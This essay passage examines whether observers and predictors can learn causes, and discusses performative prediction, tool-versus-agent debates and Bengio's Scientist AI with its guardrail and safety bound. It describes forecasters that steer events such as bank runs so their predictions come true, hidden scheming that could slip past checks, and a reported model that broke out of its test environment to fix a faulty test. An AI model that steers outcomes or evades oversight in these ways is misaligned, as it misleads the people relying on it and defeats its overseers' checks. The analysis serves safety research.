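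Being able to act does not remove every limit either. In the same example, about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. One can calculate this figure from the full set of rules, but no experiment could measure it, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died. Even an agent that could set every variable could not answer some questions of this third sort by experiment.

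These limits on a pure observer's evidence do not rule out its having beliefs about causes. The philosopher James Woodward takes causal claims to be claims about what would happen under interventions, and the intervention need not be the believer's own. A Weather Watcher could believe that a falling branch would dam the stream. The machine's successor could believe that X drives Y and be wrong. But if it only ever saw the ordinary readings, it could not discover the mistake, because the true and false beliefs lead to the same predictions. Bickhard ties content to errors that a system can detect for itself, so he would have a reason to deny that it had a causal belief at all. On the other theories, a belief can be wrong even if the believer cannot find out.

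### How an observer can learn about causes anyway

The theorem applies to an observer that makes no assumptions and sees a system only as it normally runs. Real observers often have more information.

With three or more variables, patterns of association can rule out some causal structures. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two buttons is down, and people press the buttons independently of each other. Seeing one button normally does not help an observer predict the other. But if the bell is ringing and the first button is up, the second must be down. If the bell moved the buttons, they would normally tend to move together, so an observer can conclude that it does not.

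This inference needs two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it. Faithfulness is the assumption that variables do not look independent merely because two influences cancel exactly. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) relies on both to infer a causal graph from the attention patterns inside a GPT language model. The method cannot separate X from Y because there is no third variable to compare them with.

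Assumptions about noise can settle the direction of causation even between two variables. If X is random noise with a variance of 1, and Y is X plus separate noise with a variance of 1, then Y has a variance of 2. An observer can infer that the less variable quantity is the cause if it knows that the relation is linear, that the noise is equally large in both and that nothing hidden affects both. This works because an effect varies with its cause and also has noise of its own.

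Other assumptions concern which causal links are absent. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which researchers cannot ethically induce to see how it affects the fetus. Suppose stress did its harm only through a hormone that doctors could measure, and whatever made some mothers both more stressed and more prone to complications affected the hormone only through stress. Researchers could then calculate the effect of stress from observation, by finding how stress changes the hormone and how, among mothers with similar stress, the hormone affects the fetus. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions always need assumptions beyond those needed for conclusions about association. A pure observer could not test these assumptions by experiment, but it might have been born with them.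 If so, they could be right because they had helped ancestors that did act, or by luck.

An accident can also provide the evidence that an experiment would. Suppose lightning welds X in the on position, and Y is on in nine of the next ten readings. That result is about 40 times as probable if X drives Y as if Y drives X. The observer has to assume that the lightning did not also damage Y. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses the same possibility in machine learning, where an outside change can reveal a direction of causation that the original data left open.

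The observer may not need to see the lightning. Suppose X starts being on 80 per cent of the time for some unknown reason. If X drives Y and still does so in the same way, Y will be on 74 per cent of the time. If Y drove X instead, both how often Y is on and how X responds to Y would have to have changed at the same moment. A single change is the simpler explanation, but only if causes usually change one at a time.

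Finally, an observer can watch others act. If the visitor tosses a coin to decide whether to turn X on, anyone watching learns as much from the result as the visitor does. But in the drug example, watching the doctors misled the onlooker because the doctors' choices depended on something that also affected survival. So it helps to know why people act as they do.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

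If watching other people's experiments can teach an observer about particular causes, it might also teach a general method for finding causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by training a neural network to imitate recordings of an expert. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and saw what changed. It was then told which variable to make as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

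In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The team then let the network choose its own interventions in systems where E depended mainly on D. It made its five interventions, found the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more often than those of four simpler rules, such as picking the variable most strongly correlated with the goal.

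The network must have learned something more general than a list of links, and it needed varied examples to learn it. The recordings covered 1,277 possible arrangements of links. When they covered only 428, the network did less well on new arrangements, and with 195 it did poorly. In another version, with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network experimented correctly on sets of variables that had never appeared together in the recordings.

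In a control condition, the team replaced the experiments, in both training and testing, with a period in which the network only watched the variables vary naturally. The network then did much worse at reaching its goal than when it could experiment, though better than with no information. This fits the case of the two switches, since natural variation gives some clues to causes but often not enough.

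Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. It played a game in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which feature earned a reward. The instructions included four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could still solve games in which the third feature was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

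Explanations helped in a more surprising way when the recordings were ambiguous. In one experiment, every rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape when the three differences no longer occurred together in one object.

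Pearl has argued that a system which only fits its data can learn only associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when someone else reads about them. This seems right, so a pure observer could learn about causes from testimony, as most people learn that smoking causes cancer. But their best results came from networks that could intervene when tested, so those networks were not pure observers at that point. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that active learning can be more effective, and cite the carousel kittens as part of the evidence.

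Later work supports this caution. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) compares two ways of modelling a computer system. A model that learned from chosen interventions steadily improved, while one that learned from ordinary operation kept making large errors, partly because ordinary operation covers only a limited range of conditions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) combines the two sources of knowledge. It starts with a language model that has already learned from scientific writing, then trains it further on comparisons between interventions that the model proposes.

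It is less clear how much a model learns about causes from ordinary next-word prediction. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can identify causal structure through prediction if certain conditions hold. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) argues that ordinary training does not make a transformer base its predictions only on the causally relevant parts of a text, and proposes a different training method. The two results may be compatible, because a transformer could learn causal structure under favourable conditions without relying only on it under others.

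### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt ask what a system must know if it makes good decisions. The switches can illustrate their argument. Suppose an agent that cannot see either switch bets on whether Y is on. Before it bets, someone announces a lottery that will turn X on with probability *p* and will otherwise turn Y off. If X drives Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.9*p*, so the agent should bet on "on" once *p* passes 5/9, or about 0.56. If Y drives X, the probability is only 0.5*p*, and "off" is the better bet for every *p* below 1. An outsider who knows the rules of the bet can therefore work out which switch drives the other from the value of *p* at which the agent changes its bet.

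Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent makes the best decision after every simple intervention on its environment and every lottery over such interventions. Its decisions then determine the causal structure, and the probabilities, of everything that affects its reward. If the decisions are only nearly the best, they determine an approximation that may leave out weak causal links. The proof assumes that:

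- the best decision depends on what the environment is like
- the agent knows which intervention or lottery it faces
- the decision itself does not change anything else that affects the reward
- the environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

Under the third assumption, the agent's bet does not move a switch, so the theorem hardly concerns action. Richens and Everitt give classification and prediction as examples of the tasks they cover. A system that only answered questions would need the same causal model to answer well after every intervention, as long as its answers did not alter what they were about. The readings of the machine described at the start do not determine how the switches are connected, so the theorem also implies that no method of learning from those readings alone could guarantee good bets about the switches after interventions.

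*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The paper assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that the agent always has at least two actions. For many goals, including sequences of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its permitted rate of failure.

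They prove that such an agent's choices determine the probability *P* that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.9 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.045 for goals of up to 101. An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate, and the agent can meet its goal by opening the gate either at most 60 times in 100 pulls or more than 60 times. A competent agent pursues whichever outcome is more likely. If it switches from one to the other when the number in the goal reaches about 70, the gate must open on about 70 per cent of pulls.

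The coin machine's lamp did not let us tell beliefs and penalties apart. Richens and colleagues, however, know the agent's goal at each moment and can see how its choices change with the goal, so they can separate what it has learned about the world from what it is trying to achieve. The agent might not use this information to plan, and they claim only that it is present in the agent's choices.

This information counts as representation only if it could be wrong. In the main theorem, it can differ from the truth only within the stated error. But Richens and colleagues also describe an agent that acts consistently with its own model. The same method recovers that model, which could be badly wrong. This is closer to representation as defined here, though it assumes that the agent has a model.

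But the result does not extend to all agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results may need no such model, because its choices can be the best available whatever the transition probabilities are. *E. coli* is even further from their assumptions, because nobody can give it a sequence of new goals. It better fits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model, since it only has to keep sampling the water. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models, which holds only if "general-purpose" includes competence at many multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that cannot see everything, which the original proof leaves out.

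Under their assumptions, both theorems show that sufficiently capable agents have models, but not that anything with a model must be an agent. An outsider could copy the probabilities recovered from an agent's choices into a machine with no outputs, which would then contain the same information about the world without having goals or making choices. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any given reward, but the model does not supply the reward or make the decisions.

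An agent's model need not come from its own actions. Richens and colleagues tested their method for recovering a model from an agent's choices in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from sequences of random actions, so their training did not require them to pursue a goal. The method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Somebody had to act to produce the data, but any record of the same actions and results would have given the agents the same evidence.

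The copied probabilities might represent the world only for the person who copied them, as the DNA record represented gene activity only for the researchers who read it. Any argument for this would have to rest on a theory of content such as Millikan's or Bickhard's, because the theorems concern only what information a capable agent must have.

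## A predictor that only answers questions

A machine that only stores probabilities copied from an agent's choices does nothing with them. If it also prints an answer whenever someone types a question, it has an output that people may act on, so it may no longer be a pure observer.

### Prediction with and without choice

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is an ideal system that only predicts. It receives a sequence of bits and considers every computer program that could have produced it. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards a program as soon as the program's output conflicts with the sequence. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that continue with 1. If only two programs remained, a 10-bit one that continues with 0 and a 12-bit one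 that continues with 1, their weights would be in the ratio 4 to 1, and 0 would have a probability of 0.8.

Unlike the coin machine, whose beliefs covered only two coins, this predictor covers every pattern that a computer could generate, including patterns that involve chance. Suppose one such pattern produces the sequence, and the shortest program for it has *K* bits. In a standard version of the theory, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities then add up, on average, to at most about 0.35*K*, however long the sequence goes on. For a 100-bit program, this limit is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions are off by that much or more. No real computer can run the full calculation, because no general method determines whether a program will ever produce another bit.

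AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards to the same kind of prediction. Its programs stand for possible surroundings. They take the system's actions as input and return observations and a numerical reward. AIXI follows the policy π, a rule for what to do after every possible history, that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> *R*(*q*, π)

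Here *q* ranges over the programs that fit everything so far, and *R*(*q*, π) is the total reward up to some fixed time if *q* is the true program. Suppose two programs remain, again of 10 and 12 bits. The first gives 1 point for pressing the left button and nothing for the right, while the second gives 6 points for the right and nothing for the left. Pressing left is worth 0.8 points on average and pressing right 1.2, so AIXI presses right. If the right button gave only 3 points, pressing it would be worth 0.6, and AIXI would press left, even though the programs' weights would be the same.

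Without the maximisation, AIXI would be a predictor that gives the likely results of each course of action. The mathematics cleanly separates predicting from acting, and a machine that answers questions seems to need only the predicting part. But in Solomonoff's setting, the predictions don't affect the sequence. If a person hears each prediction and always enters the less likely bit, the predictor does badly for ever. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply in this case, because the rule that generates the sequence includes the predictor, which no computer can run.

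### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review of the same title, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making people withdraw their money, an example the sociologist Robert Merton made standard in 1948. A warning about a traffic jam is self-negating if it sends so many drivers elsewhere that the road stays clear.

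Suppose a trusted machine publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Without a forecast, the probability would be 20 per cent. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when depositors read a forecast.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.162 |
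| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 97% | 95.5% | 0.0432 |

If a run counts as 1 and no run as 0, the expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *q* is the forecast and *p* is the resulting probability of a run. For three of the forecasts, *q* equals *p* once they are published, so only the second term remains. It is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, for the forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent, and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for 50 per cent. A machine that chose among these three for accuracy would never publish 50 per cent. It would leave the bank either almost safe or almost certain to fail, and it would have no reason to prefer the safe bank, because both forecasts have the same expected error. The forecast with the smallest error in the table is 97 per cent, which is slightly too high and would also make a run almost certain.

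The outcome can drift to an extreme even if nothing compares the forecasts in this way. Suppose the machine starts at 60 per cent, its owners find that runs follow 70 per cent of the time, and they retrain it to publish 70. Runs then follow 82 per cent of the time, and further retraining takes the forecast towards 95. If the forecast started somewhat below 50, it would fall towards 5. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Forecasts of 5, 50 and 95 per cent are all stable, although retraining moves nearby forecasts away from 50. A model is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is no larger than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would produce.

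*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of ordinary learning methods converges to stability. But stability is a weak guarantee of accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods designed to find stable models end up at the model with the largest error.

It would also be hard to catch the machine in a mistake. If it published 95 per cent for a hundred similar banks and about 95 of them had runs, its record would look excellent, as it would if it published 5 per cent and about five had runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows in general how to find predictors that influence events and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. The machine's answers can be wrong, as 60 per cent would be, but checking them against later events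 does not show whether it only predicted the runs or also caused them.

Some forecasts are meant to influence what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it, where the forecast does the most good if it turns out false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the world, from steering, which changes the world. Either can produce a low prediction error, so the error alone doesn't show which has occurred.

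### Having effects and choosing for them

A program might use a bank's balance sheet to forecast whether the bank will fail, then print the forecast. If people panic, the forecast has had an effect, but that doesn't mean the program was acting towards a goal, since a branch that falls across a road also has an effect without having a goal.

Suppose instead that a company tests forty such programs in forty similar towns and keeps the five with the smallest errors. Those five will tend to print extreme figures, because extreme figures made their towns easier to predict. None of the programs calculates how its figure will affect the town, but those effects explain why the five are still in use, just as germinating at the right time explains why spores have their receptors.

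Another program might work out how depositors would react to each possible figure and then print the one with the smallest expected error. The expected effect of each figure determines the output, so it seems right to say that the program acts on the town.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for this. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. The mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If someone changes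 the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

This test avoids the problem that any behaviour is ideal for some invented goal, because the result depends on what the system would do if things were different. It also works for a system with a single yes-or-no output. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method has nothing to compress in such a case and may wrongly classify the lucky rock as an agent.

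Suppose the government now guarantees all deposits, so forecasts no longer frighten anyone. Given this information, the program that works out reactions would change its output. The company's five surviving programs would not, but different programs might survive if the company repeated its trial. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case with a thermostat. It would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do so. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The same holds for most systems that learn from rewards and then stop learning.

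An honest forecaster's figure would also change after the guarantee, because the guarantee makes a run less likely. Kenton and colleagues have a further condition that separates the two cases. They cut the link between the system's output and whatever the output affects, and ask whether the system still adapts. A mouse whose choices no longer move it has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is. But an honest forecaster's figure would still rise when the bank made bad loans, even if nobody saw the forecasts. The figure tracks the risk of a run whether or not it can influence the run, so by this condition the forecast is not a decision aimed at the run.

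The result changes if the model also includes the forecaster's score. In one of their examples, a "critic" inside a learning system estimates how much reward each action will bring, and they count it as an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its estimates. They accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. A forecaster together with its training could then be an agent with respect to its score but not the bank.

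How trainers score the predictor matters more than what they call it. If they compare its forecasts with what happens after publication, it can raise its score by making events more predictable. If they use only records that existed before it printed anything, it can't raise its score by influencing events. Stuart Armstrong suggested a compromise for question-answering machines, in which the trainers erase some answers at random before anyone reads them and score only those. The bank machine would then do best by answering 20 per cent, the probability of a run when nobody sees a forecast. This removes the reward for steering, but the machine's answers then describe a world in which nobody reads them. If depositors did read "20 per cent", their reaction might make it false.

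Some researchers had proposed training a system that recommends online content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. They expected this to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was built. If it was built from data on how people reacted to earlier recommendations, then had those people's opinions shifted differently, the model would be different, and so would the system's recommendations. By their test, the system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

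### Choices inside a computation

Two older designs are meant to keep a powerful machine from acting by restricting its output. An oracle, which Nick Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014), only answers questions. A tool, in Holden Karnofsky's sense, calculates which action would best meet some criterion and displays the result, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then takes the action. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but has no reason to trick a driver into taking it.

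In an online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, one participant imagines a machine that has to find a way to get rid of a patient's disease. It tells him that he will soon die in terrible pain, and the news drives him to a painful suicide, which makes the report true and ends the disease. Another participant replies that a tool would keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. This is a good reply in the patient's case, since a doctor could phrase the diagnosis in many ways. It helps less with the bank, because the figure of "95 per cent" itself influences depositors and would change the probability of a run however tactfully it was worded.

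Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. One is economic. If a person who checks each decision takes up half the time of a process, then even an infinitely fast machine can only double its speed, so there is pressure to remove the person. The other reason bears more directly on pure observers. Many of the techniques that make a system good at prediction involve choices:

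- which parts of an input to concentrate on
- how long to calculate before answering
- which examples to learn from
- which experiment to run next.

Gwern regards these choices as actions, and a system that learns to make them well will predict better with less data and computation. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers that the algorithm can control to varying degrees. A perfect predictor with no agency would then be unlikely, because becoming a better predictor would mean becoming more of an agent.

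But a choice can have a goal that isn't about the world. A person working out 17 × 24 may decide to do 17 × 20 first, and that choice succeeds if it helps her get 408. She would use the same order whatever anyone planned to do with the answer. Similarly, a program that spends longer on the blurred part of a photograph does so to produce a better description. If Kenton and colleagues' test varied only what happens after the description is produced, the program would still spend longer on the blurred part. Like Watzl's listener, it is active without changing anything around it.

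The last item on the list is different because it can affect the world outside the system. Choosing which stored photograph to study affects nothing outside, but choosing which street to photograph next may send someone there with a camera. An experiment can reveal causes that passive data leave open because it sets a variable in the world. So the boundary between observing and acting that Gwern doubts does exist, although a system that people call a predictor may do both. A machine confined to stored data only observes, which limits what it can learn.

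Gwern also has a proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, so it can match whatever a tool achieves. This supports the economic prediction, but it doesn't show that a tool is an agent.

A stronger worry is that the internal choices of a capable predictor might include planning. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, including itself. The best plan may well be to give the tool control of something. The tool hasn't acted if it only prints this plan, but a person who trusts the plan and follows it will turn the observer into an agent.

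### How Scientist AI is meant to avoid having goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design called Scientist AI that takes up many of these points. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes it as a system that makes predictions about the world without the agency to act independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarises the original 2025 proposal, in which a world model represents possible theories and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Training both from scratch should bring their answers close to the Bayesian posterior. The resulting system could speed up science or act as a guardrail that checks what another, agentic system is about to do.

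*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of a predictor that only answers questions. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor's target is the posterior given a prior and a fixed body of data. The prior covers causal models of the world and could favour those with short descriptions, which makes the target related to Solomonoff's predictor.

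Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and so may pick up the aims of the people who wrote it. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Scientist AI would change the data so that a sentence on a website becomes a record that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date, with the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. If an advertisement calls a toaster safe, a text predictor learns to write like the advertisement, while the Predictor has to estimate how likely the toaster is to be safe, given the maker's claim and everything else in the data.

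The second measure is consequence-invariant training, which must not reward, rank or select any version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The rule also forbids choosing between saved versions by how well they did in use. What happens after an answer may enter the data for a later training run, but only as one more record. The company with the forty forecasting programs would break this rule. A Predictor's score depends on data that its answers cannot alter. By the reasoning about the critic, training may therefore favour a good fit to that data, but making the town calmer or more frightened does not improve the score.

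Bengio and colleagues also address self-fulfilling forecasts. The Predictor treats publishing an answer as an intervention, in Pearl's sense. One can ask it for the probability of a run if someone publishes 5 per cent, or if someone publishes 95 per cent, and each question has a definite answer. A forecast *q* is consistent if the Predictor still gives *q* after accounting for the publication of *q*. The bank has three consistent forecasts, and separate code called the scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

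One of those rules, a guardrail, compares the odds of a harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of the ratio between them exceeds a threshold. If the system stays silent, the odds of a run at the bank are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Publishing a forecast of 95 per cent raises the odds to 19, which is 76 times as high, and the logarithm of 76 is about 4.3. Publishing a forecast of 5 per cent lowers the odds to about 0.05, and the logarithm of the ratio is about −1.6. With a threshold of 1, the system would have to withhold the 95 per cent forecast but could publish the 5 per cent one.

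A scaffold that picks 5 per cent because it keeps the bank safe passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because it would publish a different forecast if optimistic ones caused runs. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even though the Predictor isn't. Their design puts the choice where people can see it, which is better than hiding it in the pursuit of accuracy. But the observer is then a component of a larger system, as the recording machinery was in the gut bacterium.

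### Objections to the safety argument

Even if training never rewards steering, it might produce a Predictor that steers by accident. Bengio and colleagues respond with a bound. They group possible Predictors by how far they are from the target, and call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would make a certain harm too likely. At any stage of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

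*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training has favoured some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which random errors rarely do, and that *C* is small because training has no signal that points towards harm. Both arguments are plausible for a Predictor that would have to deceive its users for months, but they apply much less to the bank, where a single answer can do the damage. That answer need not be false, since 95 per cent is consistent. In that case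 safety depends entirely on the scaffold and on whether the Predictor estimates the harm correctly, and the guarantee Bengio and colleagues offer excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

A related objection is that a highly capable system may develop aims that its training never rewarded. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. That model was solving tasks, so it is better evidence about systems rewarded for results than about one that only fits old data. Still, the Predictor might contain a process whose aims appear in none of its statements. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to support its answers with explicit statements whose probabilities must agree with one another, so hidden scheming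 should either show up in those statements or make the Predictor fit its data less well. They concede that some internal states may have no verbal form, and that how to find out what a model really believes remains a partly open problem.

Retraining may cause trouble more slowly. Each round of training ignores the effects of its own answers, but the next round uses data from a world that those answers have changed. At the bank, this was enough to move the forecast from 60 per cent towards 95. The Predictor has some protection, because its data would show that the forecasts caused the bank runs, and it could report this. It is harder to make the people who run it indifferent to the consequences of its answers. If they abandon designs whose answers turned out badly and fund those whose answers turned out well, they are selecting for consequences. The proposal forbids this, although sensible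 organisations normally do it.

By the summer of 2026 the proposal was still mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into records but gives no finished method for doing so. It also leaves open whether its guarantees hold when several Predictors interact. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September, *AI Safety* (2026) described a larger system that includes the Predictor. An agentic program might propose a software patch, the Predictor would estimate its effects, and other, partly independent controls would check the result.

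A simple way to test a trained Predictor would be to ask it for the probability of a bank run if nobody published a forecast, while varying what it is told about how depositors react to published forecasts. If those reactions revealed nothing else about the bank, an honest answer would stay at 20 per cent. If the answer changed, it would be influenced by the effects of forecasts, which are irrelevant to the question.
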